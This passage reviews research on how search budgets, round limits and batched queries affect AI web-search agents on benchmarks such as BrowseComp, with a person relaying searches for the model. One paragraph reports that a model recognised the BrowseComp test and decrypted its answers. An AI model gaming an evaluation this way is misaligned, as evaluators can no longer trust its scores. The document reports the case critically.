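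These figures still don't isolate the effect of searching, because the effort setting controls how much the model reasons. A model that reasons longer may write better queries, read the results more carefully and reject wrong candidates it would otherwise have accepted. If it also searches more as a result, the number of searches partly reflects the extra reasoning, and forcing the low-effort model to make 27 searches might help much less than raising its effort setting. With the best retriever, the smaller model found 17.37% of the evidence at low effort and 49.29% at high effort, so better retrieval accounts for some of the improvement. But the model could have found more evidence by writing better queries as easily as by making more of them.

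The table also shows that the larger model at low effort, with the best retriever, answered 24.94% of questions correctly using about two searches per question, while the smaller model at high effort, with BM25, answered 21.08% correctly using about 27. This comparison matters to anyone who has to run the searches by hand.

### Changing only the budget

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind BrowseComp-Plus, ran one of the widest tests of a search budget in *IterResearch*. Their agent starts each round with only the question, a report it keeps revising, and its last action and the result, rather than rereading a growing transcript. It can therefore continue for thousands of rounds with a context window of only 40,000 tokens.

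The paper tests an agent on 200 BrowseComp questions, raising the maximum number of rounds from 2 to 2,048. The body of the paper reports that accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, but the abstract gives 3.5% to 42.5%. Accuracy on a single pass over 200 questions must be a multiple of 0.5%, so the 50.1% is either an average of several passes or a mistake. Even on the lower figures, the gain is 39 percentage points, far too large to be chance.

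Most of the improvement in accuracy came as the limit rose from 16 to 128 rounds. At the highest limit the agent used 80.1 rounds on average, and its average use levelled off over about the same range of limits as its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that stopping this agent early made it much less accurate, but not that an agent which is ready to answer should continue. A person relaying for this agent who gave up after 16 rounds would have missed most of the gain, although some rounds were for opening pages or other actions rather than searching.

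The gain may also depend on how the agent keeps its notes. Chen, Qiao and colleagues used the same data to train a conventional agent, which kept everything in its transcript and had a 64,000-token context window. It scored 25.4% on BrowseComp, against 37.3% for the IterResearch agent. A relay in an ordinary chat window works like the conventional agent, since everything the person pastes stays in the conversation. The relay might therefore gain less from extra rounds than the IterResearch curve suggests, unless the model periodically writes a summary and the person starts a new chat from that summary.

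A higher limit can help only if the agent was hitting the old one. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent on a different task, answering questions from a database of linked facts. On a set of 258 questions, a limit of 10 tool calls cut the agent off on 118 of them, and it got 63.6% right. A limit of 30 cut it off on only 11, and higher limits brought no measurable gain. With enough room, the agent needed only about 13 rounds on average, but the limit had to be more than twice that to avoid cutting off the longer runs. Someone deciding how many searches to relay should likewise plan for the long runs, because a limit set at the average would cut many of them off.

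Returns can also diminish well before raising the limit stops helping. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested how well Gemini-3-Flash could use tools to work out what a speaker was referring to. The model got 23.21% of 280 examples right with one tool call, 63.93% with six, and 73.93% with sixteen. The first five extra calls added about 41 percentage points, and the next ten added 10.

### Making an agent continue

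Agents often stop before they have used all the tool calls they are allowed. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tested three open models on 100 BrowseComp questions. In one experiment, they told the model how many tool calls it could make and varied that number. When they raised the limit for one model, Qwen3, from 15 calls to 50, it made only slightly more calls and its accuracy fell.

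Zeng and colleagues then tried a more forceful method, granting the model more calls each time it gave an answer and telling it to explore other approaches. After one extension, GLM-4.5 made more than twice as many calls, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several extensions. Accuracy declined with further extensions. They suggest that models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs.

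In a sample of only 100 questions, GLM-4.5 answered eight more correctly, and some of that improvement could be luck. The method also changes more than the budget, because an instruction to try something else suggests that the model's answer may be wrong. The finding is still useful for a relay, since the person can easily give the same instruction when the model stops too soon, though it would be unwise to repeat it indefinitely.

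The purpose of the extra searches seems to matter more than their number. GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 calls to find an answer to a BrowseComp question but only 18.0 to check one. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using more calls, both starting with eight independent runs per question. The most common answer from those runs was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of runs to 32 took about 560 more calls and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having the model check the answers from the original eight runs, and weighting the vote accordingly, took about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45%. Each additional percentage point therefore took about 110 calls through more searching and about 11 through checking.

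A person relaying searches wouldn't want to run either version in full, but the lesson also applies to a single run. Once the model has a plausible candidate, a few searches that could rule it out are probably more useful than many searches for alternatives.

### Gains that follow the logarithm of the budget

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, tested much larger budgets. In their system, ordinary search agents called "Searchers" each work on one query. A "Navigator" collects their findings in a graph of evidence and claims, looks for gaps and contradictions, and sends out more Searchers to resolve them. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.0% to 86.2% as the Searchers' total use increased from 0.4 million to 25.6 million tokens per question. Across eleven configurations, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget.

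The largest budget is 64 times the smallest, which is six doublings. A line through the two end points is

accuracy (%) = 55.0 + 5.2 × log₂(tokens ÷ 0.4 million)

so each doubling adds about 5.2 points. The first doubling costs 0.4 million tokens per question and the last costs 12.8 million, 32 times as much for the same gain. Zhang and colleagues saw no flattening at the largest budget, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten within three more doublings.

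This is weaker evidence for long chains than it may seem, because most of the extra budget went to running Searchers in parallel, up to 64 at the start, rather than to making any one chain longer. Also, 55.0% is the score of a single Searcher without the Navigator, so the curve appears to include the benefit of adding the Navigator as well as that of using more tokens. With a single initial Searcher, adding the Navigator raised the score to 62.2%.

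More searching without that coordination helped very little. When Zhang and colleagues ran eight independent Searchers and took the most common answer, accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 55.0% for one Searcher. With each of two stronger models as Searchers, the vote did worse than a single run. When the Navigator directed the work, starting with eight Searchers, accuracy reached 74.5%. The Navigator reads what the Searchers found before it decides what to look for next, so its follow-up searches depend on earlier results. The comparison is good evidence that acting on those results matters, even though the number of rounds may be small.

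In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar curves outside web search when it gave agents increasing token budgets on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics and other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that take a skilled person longer generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones.

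AISI concludes that an agent's score should be reported as a curve against budget, not as a single number. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower limit on what the agent can do. Likewise, if a person in a relay trial runs ten queries and the model fails, the trial shows only what ten queries achieved, and thirty might give a different result.

Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI says that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Answers to BrowseComp questions are also fairly easy to check, which may be why budgets matter so much there. An agent asked for a market analysis has no such way to check its answer.

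*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tested models on an open-ended task, proposing research ideas. Across five models, the average quality score was 6.56 with a budget of five tool calls and 6.60 with a budget of twenty. The models made only 4.2 to 7.7 calls on average when allowed twenty. The test covered only ten papers, and one of the five models improved when its budget rose from ten to twenty calls. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that BrowseComp curves apply to reports and proposals.

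### Why failed runs are longer

Logs of finished runs often seem to contradict these experiments. In *K-BrowseComp*, each model could make up to ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.21 searches on the questions it got wrong and 7.09 on those it got right. Eight other models also searched more on questions they got wrong, though one of them only negligibly. The only exception was a model that hardly searched at all.

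An agent usually stops searching when it thinks it has the answer, so it searches longer on hard questions, which it also gets wrong more often. Lower accuracy in longer runs therefore doesn't show that the extra searches did harm.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every search has the same chance *p* of finding the answer, and the agent stops when it succeeds or when it has made *n* searches. Its chance of success is

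1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an agent gets 100 easy questions, where each search has a 30% chance of finding the answer, and 100 hard ones, where the chance is 3%. It stops when it finds the answer or after ten searches. It will answer about 97 of the easy questions and 26 of the hard ones. Doubling the limit to 20 would raise overall accuracy from about 62% to 73%, because each extra search is another chance to find the answer. But with the limit at ten, successful runs will average 3.5 searches and failed runs will all have ten, so anyone looking only at the log would think that searching led to failure.

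Suppose instead that the agent would never answer the hard questions it missed, however long it searched, perhaps because it has settled on a wrong candidate and won't reconsider. The log would look the same, but a higher limit would not produce any more correct answers. The lengths of successful and failed runs therefore can't show whether more searching would help. To find out, somebody has to raise the limit and check whether the agent answers more questions correctly.

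*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to discover the hidden rules of simulated environments. In one of these, a grid game, the experimenters controlled the difficulty by increasing the number of symbols with hidden effects from one to five. As the game got harder, the agents made more tool calls and their scores fell. This confirms that difficulty alone can produce the pattern in the logs, although the task was not web search.

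Comparisons between models can make searching look more useful than it is, because strong models tend to search more and answer better. Within one model's runs, the bias is reversed, because hard questions tend to lead to both more searches and more wrong answers. Much of the evidence here shows both patterns, but neither measures what an extra search would do.

### When more searches did not help

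*K-BrowseComp* also includes a 100-question test that doubles the limit from 10 searches to 20. Accuracy fell from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B and rose from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE, a Korean model. Chance could easily produce changes of one and four questions.

The result is weaker evidence about long searches than it first appears. In the main test, Gemma averaged about 7.4 searches per question with a limit of ten, so it often had searches left over. If either model improved, it was K-EXAONE, which averaged about 9.3. A limit of 20 is also only just inside the range where the IterResearch agent made most of its gains. Neither model was among the strongest tested. GPT-5.5 got 45.67% of the main set right, against 23.33% for Gemma and 10.33% for K-EXAONE. If AISI's finding about newer models applies to web search, GPT-5.5 might have gained more from the extra ten searches. *K-BrowseComp* warns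 that its comparison of failed and successful runs does not show that ten searches were enough.

Its examples do show two kinds of error that a larger search budget doesn't fix. One question asked for a song from a television drama's soundtrack. The model should have identified the drama first, but it started with clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama, and then looked for evidence within that drama's soundtrack. Further searches only supported the mistake. In other runs, the model found evidence for each clue separately but never checked whether any one candidate matched all of them.

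Training can reduce the number of searches an agent needs. *PrimeSeeker* introduces an agent trained to identify things from descriptions and then use their names in later queries, as the lighthouse question requires. The paper compares this agent with MiroThinker on two editions of xbench-DeepSearch, a benchmark of multi-step search questions, with a limit of 300 tool calls per question. On the earlier edition, the PrimeSeeker agent solved 91% of the questions with an average of 21.8 calls, while MiroThinker solved 85% with an average of 99.9. On the later, harder edition, the PrimeSeeker agent solved 68% with an average of 68.6 calls, while MiroThinker solved 58% with an average of 144.2.

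That comparison was generous in that the experimenters ended a question as soon as any answer matched the reference answer, and otherwise let the agent retry up to five times. A person with a real question has no reference answer and has to decide which attempt to believe. With only one attempt, PrimeSeeker scored 76.0% and MiroThinker 77.2% on the earlier edition, and they scored 41.0% and 57.2% on the harder one. MiroThinker's single-attempt scores come from its developers' own tests, so conditions may have differed. PrimeSeeker may well reach a right answer sooner, but these results don't show that its first answer is more reliable. SearchAtlas gives firmer support for the general point, since two of its agents reached similar overall accuracy at very different search depths.

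A better search engine can also raise accuracy with fewer searches. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with the best retriever in BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.12% and its average number of searches fell from 23.23 to 21.74. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.58% to 35.42%, also with fewer searches. Only the retriever changed, so this comparison is as well controlled as the budget experiments. The improvement was also larger than the one gpt-oss-20B got from making 13 more searches at high effort.

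The effect of changing search engines depends on the model. In *K-BrowseComp*, switching from Perplexity's search service to Exa lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12 points and raised K-EXAONE's by 3. Someone setting up a relay should try more than one search engine before concluding that the model needs more rounds, because changing engines takes little effort, while extra rounds add work every time.

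### What the 2026 frontier models score

By late 2026, the best models answered about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. An autumn ranking by Steel.dev, which collects published benchmark results, put GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2% and GPT-6 Astra second. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as state of the art on browsing. The two accounts may not conflict, because the ranking combines results from different setups. In the table from which Steel.dev took Astra's score, GPT-5.6 Sol has only 90.4%, just below Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%.

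Differences of a point or two between such scores therefore mean little. An earlier version of the ranking, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, shows a larger difference, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% when several agents worked together. The ranking's entries describe the tools and the effort setting but not the number of searches, so a person can't tell from "maximum effort" how many queries they would have to run.

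High scores on BrowseComp also need some caution because its answers have leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have reached the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model can find them while searching. It also reports cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Leaks could distort the budget curves as well as the scores, since an agent that makes more searches has more chances to find a leaked answer. BrowseComp-Plus largely avoids this problem because its agents can search only a fixed collection of documents.

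The most useful figure for judging a relay comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, because OpenRouter reports the turn limit. It tested four models on BrowseComp with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. As of 11 August 2026, the best result was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 at high effort with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns. The 95% confidence range was 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes the 90.8% in Steel.dev's source.

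The setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a limit of 25 turns had little effect on Opus 5's performance. The much smaller IterResearch agent of 2025 would have been near the start of its steepest gains at 25 rounds. The number of rounds a hard question needs has apparently fallen considerably as models have improved, which makes a relay more practical than the older curves imply. However, OpenRouter's limit applies to turns, and a model can send several searches in one turn, so a person might still have to run many more than 25 queries.

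## Sending searches in batches to cut the number of rounds

In a relay, the model can give the person several queries at once, and the person runs them all before returning to the model. This reduces the number of rounds but not the number of searches. For hard questions and a strong model, batches of about three queries cut the number of rounds by half to two thirds with no measurable loss of accuracy. Larger batches save few additional rounds and require many more searches.

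The untidy lighthouse run, with six searches and a depth of three, shows where the saving comes from. The model can send "Isobel Tarrant school" and "Isobel Tarrant biography" together, since both need only her name. It can then send its last three queries together, since they need only the name Melbrook. Six rounds of searching become three, but no batch could make it two. In general, if a run has *S* searches and a dependent depth of *D*, and the model sends at most *w* searches per round, then

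rounds ≥ the larger of *D* and *S* ÷ *w*

The typical MiroThinker run measured by Sang and colleagues had about 100 searches and a depth of 26. Batches of four could at best cut that to 26 rounds, and bigger batches couldn't reduce it further. The GPT-5 version had about 18 searches and a depth of three, so its searches could in principle fit into three rounds of six. Agents don't reach these minimums, because often a search only becomes worth trying after an earlier one has failed. Opening a page also takes a separate round after the search that found it.

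### Three calls per round instead of one

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of this trade-off in *W&D* (short for "Wide and Deep"). They gave GPT-5, at medium effort, the first 100 BrowseComp questions. Each call either searched Google or opened a page and extracted something from it. Before each round, a message told the model how many calls to make and how many rounds it had left. When it ran out of rounds, it had to answer with what it had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

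| Calls per round | Limit of 10 rounds | Limit of 25 | Limit of 50 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (9.7) | 55% (20.3) | 60% (31.9) | 66% (45.7) |
| 2 | 45% (9.6) | 62% (17.4) | 63% (26.5) | 68% (27.1) |
| 3 | 48% (9.2) | 68% (16.0) | 66% (21.0) | 68% (23.8) |
| 5 | 53% (9.1) | 65% (15.6) | 64% (18.4) | 60% (19.9) |
| 8 | 56% (10.0) | 67% (13.4) | 65% (15.7) | 63% (15.2) |

Without any tools, the model got 8% right. With one tool call per round, it got 66% right in 45.7 rounds, and with three, it got 68% right in 16.0. Those two results come from runs with different round limits, but when both setups were limited to 100 rounds, making three calls per round took about half as many rounds as making one.

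With 100 questions, a score near 67% has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the difference between 66% and 68% is not meaningful. The drop to 60% with five calls per round at the highest limit is probably also due to chance, although Lin and colleagues take it as a sign that wide batches stop helping in long runs. Two patterns are harder to attribute to chance. At a limit of 25 rounds, all four settings with more than one call per round beat the single call by 7 to 13 points, and at a limit of ten, accuracy rose with every increase in calls per round.

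The number of calls matters as much to a person running the searches as the number of rounds, and it can be estimated from the instructions. The model had to make the stated number of calls per round or one more, except in the last round, which contains the answer. An average of 16.0 rounds therefore means about 15 batches of three or four calls.

| Setting | Correct | Rounds | Approximate calls |
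|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per round, limit 100 | 66% | 45.7 | 45 |
| 3 per round, limit 25 | 68% | 16.0 | 45–60 |
| 8 per round, limit 25 | 67% | 13.4 | 100–110 |
| 1 per round, limit 25 | 55% | 20.3 | 19 |
| 8 per round, limit 10 | 56% | 10.0 | 70–80 |

Cutting the rounds from 46 to 16 took few extra calls, if any, but cutting them from 16 to 13 took about twice as many calls. At the lower level of accuracy, going from 20 rounds to 10 took about four times as many calls. Batches of three look worthwhile for a relay, but batches of eight only make sense if each round takes far more time or effort than each search.

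The 13-point gap between one and three calls per round, at a limit of 25 rounds, isn't due to batching alone, because the model with three calls per round also made two or three times as many calls in total. It is still the right comparison for someone willing to go back to the model at most 25 times.

Batching also made the software cheaper and faster. Reaching 66% with single calls cost $102.50 per 100 questions and took an average of 1,523 seconds per question, while reaching 68% with three calls per round cost $65.70 and took 904 seconds. The model reasons once per batch instead of once per call, and the calls in a batch run at the same time. A person running the queries still benefits from the reduced reasoning, but not from simultaneous calls.

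Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two open models gained much less. With three calls per round, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 38% to 39% and its average fell from 78.0 rounds to 52.5. Qwen3-235B went from 8% to 11%, but its rounds rose from 18.5 to 52.1, so a relay would have become slower.

They also varied the width during a run. Starting with three calls per round and dropping to two after round 25 and one after round 50 scored 74%, against 68% for three throughout. Starting with one and building up to three scored 63%. They conclude that an agent should explore widely first and then narrow down, which is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The narrowing and constant schedules gave the same instruction for the first 25 rounds, and the average run lasted only 23.5, so many questions ended before the schedules differed. The six-point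 difference must come from the longer runs or chance. When the model chose its own width, between one and four calls, it scored 72% in 26.6 rounds, which suggests that a relay doesn't need a schedule.

### The same number of searches in fewer rounds

A cleaner comparison would hold the number of searches fixed and change only how the model groups them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *CHART*, where they trained two copies of a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same questions with the same reward. One copy could send one search per round for up to 25 rounds, and the other could send up to five per round for up to five rounds, so each could run at most 25 searches.

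| | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Rounds of searching | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Searches | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Text read by the model (tokens) | 67,000 | 26,500 |

The batching model ran about the same number of searches in less than a quarter of the rounds. The paper also claims better accuracy, but each model was run only once on 150 questions, and the difference of 77 correct answers to 71 could easily be due to chance. The batching model also read less text, because it reread its transcript fewer times.

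The model averaged 2.5 rounds, so most of the questions it got right must have had short chains. A chain of five dependent searches can't fit into two or three rounds unless the model skips links by guessing. The result doesn't carry over to questions where the typical depth is 16 or 26.

The model needed training before batches worked. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that forcing the untrained model to search in parallel lowered its accuracy on research questions, though they don't say by how much. *ParaAgent* (2026), which tests models on calling software tools, similarly found that a small model that sent calls in parallel without regard to their dependencies did no better than one that sent them one at a time. Batching is apparently a skill that GPT-5 had and many smaller models lack.

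Even a model trained to batch its searches may do so only when the prompt resembles the ones it was trained on. A copy trained with a single prompt sent several searches in 91% of its rounds when given that prompt, 45% when given other prompts that asked for parallel searching or described it, and 2% when given prompts that didn't mention it. Much of *CHART* is about fixing this by changing the prompts during training.

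Larger models also differ in how many queries they send at once. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) recorded how models searched a library of formal mathematics when they could choose the number of queries. GPT-5.4 sent three in 77% of its search rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent two in 82%. Gemini 3 Flash sent more than one in only 8%. Someone setting up a relay should therefore state in every message how many queries the model should send per round. Lin and colleagues found that repeating the instruction before each round worked better than giving it once at the start.

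### Following several leads at once

An agent can also use width to pursue separate lines of search. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoSearch, a system for cases where several leads look equally good. A model judges whether the next step is clear. If it isn't, the model writes up to five hypotheses, and a separate search starts from each. Every branch runs for several steps and may abandon its hypothesis. In another call, the model compares the evidence from all the branches and either answers the question or proposes new hypotheses.

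With Kimi K2.5 on a small subset of BrowseComp, a single line of search made 42.1 calls per question and got 58.3% right in 238 seconds. HypoSearch made 139.2 calls and got 66.7% right in 294 seconds. Its branches ran simultaneously, so it made more than three times as many calls in only 24% more time.

The paper doesn't give the size of the subset, but the scores fit a set of 60 questions, so the gain is about five more correct answers. Two other models also improved on the same subset, by about six and eight questions. On BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese counterpart, all three gained between 11 and 15 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. Much of the gain comes from making several attempts. Running five independent searches and taking the most common answer gave Kimi 65.0% on the small subset, with about 205 calls. Voting helped much less in *Argus*, where eight searches scored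 barely a point higher than one. The two papers use different models and tools, so it's hard to say which result is typical.

The 24% figure doesn't apply to a person, who runs searches one after another and would have to make all 139 calls. The relay could still collect the next query from each of five branches and give them to the person as a batch. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many rounds the branches took, so it is unknown how many rounds this would save.

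Their analysis of failures helps show when branching is useful. GPT-4.1 and human experts labeled the point at which failed runs became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures came from the early choice of direction. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the figure was about 6%. Most errors there came later, when the agent put its evidence together, and extra leads can do little for a run that already has the right documents.

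An agent exploring several directions still needs search results to decide which ones to pursue. In *TreeSeeker*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that keeps several directions open, drops the weak ones and returns to earlier forks. When they disabled its ability to branch and return, its score on xbench-DeepSearch fell by 8.3 points.

### What makes a good batch

Lin and colleagues read their agents' logs to find out why batches helped, and they describe three cases. In one, the question combined a football referee's nationality with yellow cards, substitutions and a range of years. The single-call agent put all these conditions into one query and found little. The batching agent sent simpler queries about particular referees' matches, which a search engine handles better.

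In another case, the agents had to find a United Nations figure on women in North African parliaments. The single-call agent took 22.25% from the first database it reached, while the batching agent compared several sources and chose 24.3% from a UN yearbook. In the third case, the page-reading tool failed to open a PDF containing a tuition table, and the tool's language model made up an answer. The single-call agent accepted it, but the batching agent had queried the tool several times, got conflicting answers, and looked elsewhere.

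These three examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanisms but don't measure them. Comparing sources should help just as much in a relay, where a person fetches them. The invented tuition figure is less of a worry there, because the person would notice that the PDF hadn't opened. Simpler queries don't require a batch, since the model could send them one at a time, but a limit of one query per round encourages it to pack too much into each query.

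A batch of near-identical queries wastes the effort of the person running them. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, found that when four searches start independently from the same question, their first queries are often almost identical, and the searches then fail together. In one example, all four put every name in the question into a single query, found the same wrong grant number and never recovered. To fix this, they had the model write sixteen possible first queries in one response, then started the four searches from the queries that shared the fewest words. The share of multi-hop questions that at least one search answered correctly rose by five to seven points in four of the five models tested. On GAIA, picking four of the sixteen at random instead lost most of the gain.

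That measure gives credit if any of the four answers is right, which is generous because a user has to pick one. But the advice is easy to follow in a relay, by asking for more queries than the person will run and keeping the ones that differ most. The queries should look for different things. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), an agent averaged 41.6% over seven sets of questions when its parallel queries covered different points, and 39.7% when they were rephrasings of one another. The agent missed information with too few queries per round and got repetitive or irrelevant results with too many.

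Logs from BrowseComp support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues found the highest success rate in runs that searched for named candidates and often switched between them. The success rate was only 25% for runs that named candidates but seldom switched, and 26% for runs that switched often without naming any.

### Queries whose words are not yet known

No batch can contain "river at Melbrook" before a search has returned the name Melbrook, unless the model guesses it. Guessing is the only way a wider batch can replace a step in a chain of searches, and the number of queries needed grows quickly. If the model could name five engineers who might have designed the Skarrow Head lighthouse, it could search for the education of all five at once and save a round. If it then had to guess among five possible towns for each engineer, it would need 25 queries to save two rounds. If the right engineer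 was not among the five, all of those queries would be wasted.

The threshold problem from Gwern's essay gives an exact version of this trade. If the learner asks for *w* labels per round instead of one, it can cut the remaining interval into *w* + 1 equal parts and keep the one that contains the threshold. After *r* rounds, the interval has length 1 ÷ (*w* + 1)^*r*. Getting it down to 1/1,024 takes:

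| Labels per round | Rounds | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the number of rounds takes only 50% more labels. Removing the last few rounds takes far more, and doing everything in one round takes about a hundred times as many labels as going step by step. The GPT-5 results follow roughly the same pattern, with the first reduction in rounds easier to achieve than later ones. Web search is harder than the toy problem in one respect, because a model can only guess names it already has, while the learner in the toy problem can list every possible position of the threshold. In the football example, the batching agent's queries included the names of two Brazilian referees, José Roberto Wright and Renato Marsiglia, which it must have known from training or from an earlier result.

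Research on reasoning without web search has found tasks where width is a very poor substitute for depth. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studies graph connectivity, where a model must work out whether points in a network are joined. Following the links in one long line of reasoning took far less computation than combining many short attempts. Once the line was long enough, though, running more attempts in parallel became the better use of computation.

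### The claim that working in sequence is better

Some researchers argue that agents should avoid parallel work altogether. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) describes an agent that writes a plan, runs one query at a time, and reconsiders the plan after each result. Prateek argues that parallel agents working on separate sub-topics don't see each other's findings, so they repeat searches and can't change course when one of them discovers something. The agent scored 46.21 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks that ask for a report. Prateek's earlier design, which divided a topic into parts and researched them in parallel, scored 34.72.

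The problem with isolated agents is real, but the scores don't measure its effect, because the two designs differ in more than the order of their searches and there is no test of the new agent with only that order changed. Google's research agent, based on the same Gemini 2.5 Pro model, scored higher, at 49.71. The new agent is also only partly sequential, since it has three copies of the model answer each query in parallel and merges the results.

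For the general claim, Prateek relies on *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025), which found that sequential reasoning beat parallel reasoning in 43 of 45 comparisons (95.6%). The tests used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with no web search. In the parallel condition, a model attempted each problem three, six or nine separate times, and the most common answer became the final one. In the sequential condition, each attempt could build on the earlier ones, with the same total number of tokens. The largest gap was 76.7% against 30.0%. Each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which may have favored the sequential condition, since a later attempt could continue one that had run out of room.

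Separate attempts at a problem never exchange information, and someone has to choose between them at the end. In a batch of searches, by contrast, one model writes all the queries and reads all the results before it decides what to do next. A relay that sends three queries per round still works in sequence from one round to the next, so the 95.6% figure isn't evidence against it.

The figure is also disputed as a general rule. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews other sequential methods and finds none shown to produce better answers than parallel attempts when the model has had no special training. A common failure is that the model keeps returning to the same answers. For agents that use tools, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that longer single runs stopped improving and could then get worse, while parallel runs often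 included a right answer that the agent failed to pick.

### Lists fixed in advance

The widest possible batch is a complete list of queries, written before any results come in. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) provides the closest test of this. In its agent, a planner divides a question into sub-tasks and gives each to a searcher. Normally, the planner adds one batch of sub-tasks at a time, after reading what the last batch found and how confident each searcher was. The paper compares this planner with one that wrote the whole plan first and patched it later, and with one that wrote a plan and never changed it. All three used Qwen3-32B.

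| Plan | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown batch by batch | 47.3% | 55.3% | 65.0% |
| Written first, patched later | 42.0% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Written first, never changed | 33.3% | 42.7% | 55.0% |

The fixed plan lost 10 to 14 points. On the 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, it got 50 right instead of 71, a difference too large to be luck. Patching recovered more than half of that loss, but it took 21% to 35% more searches and page views than growing the plan, because some of them went to branches that the planner would not have started if it had waited for results.

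A fixed list of queries would probably do worse than the fixed plan did, because the plan fixed only the division into sub-tasks. Each searcher could still read its results and choose its next query. But the fixed plan did no worse than an ordinary agent with the same model, which scored 31.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. That agent could change direction after every result but kept everything in one long transcript. For a model of this size, dividing the work into manageable pieces seems to matter about as much as being able to revise the plan.

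People who review research literature have long faced the same choice, because a systematic review normally starts with a written search protocol. In *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005) traced how they and their colleagues had found the 495 sources cited in a review of how innovations spread through health services. The protocol, which covered 15 databases and a hand search of 32 journals, produced 30% of the sources. "Snowballing", which means following a paper's references or looking up later papers that cite it, produced 51%, and personal knowledge or contacts produced 24%. (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some sources were found by more than one route.) Five sources, including a major review, were found by chance.

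Snowballing is a dependent search because nobody can look up a paper's references before finding the paper, so a list of queries written on the first day can't include those steps. The part of snowballing that the team could time, looking up later citations, took about a day and turned up a useful paper every 15 minutes, compared with every 40 minutes for the database searches and every nine hours for the search by hand.

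The audit covers only one review. It records how the team first found each source, so it doesn't prove that the protocol couldn't have found the rest. Better database queries might have found some of them. The sources also came from 13 research traditions, each with its own vocabulary, which made it unusually hard to choose search terms in advance.

Fixed lists do much better when the terms are standard. Greenhalgh and Peacock cite earlier work on Cochrane reviews, which assess medical treatments. Four databases held most of the high-quality trials in those reviews, and the largest alone held 79% of them. Searching 26 more added only 2.4%. A person with a well-chosen list could cover most of a question like that without reporting back to the model.

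## Working out what it costs a person to run the searches

In a relay, the person's labour is the time they spend running searches and passing back the results. The relay also delays the answer, because the model can't continue until the person is free to run its next batch. Labour depends mainly on the number of searches and delay on the number of rounds, so a run can be low in one and high in the other.

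### Labour and delay

The two costs can be written as

labour = *S* × *s* + *R* × *r*

delay = *R* × *w*

where *S* is the number of searches and *s* is the time it takes to run one and return its results. *R* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the overhead of a round, such as finding the conversation again, reading the request and sending the reply. The *w* in the second formula is the average wait until the person is free (a length of time here, not the width of a batch). Whoever needs the answer has to wait through both the labour and the delay, plus the model's own thinking time.

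Suppose a search takes 40 seconds and each round adds 30 seconds. The two-hour wait in the last column is also an assumption, which might fit someone who checks for requests between other tasks.

| Run | Searches | Rounds | Labour | Waiting, at two hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short look-up | 4 | 4 | Under 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| GPT-5 version on BrowseComp | 21 | 3 | About 16 minutes | 6 hours |
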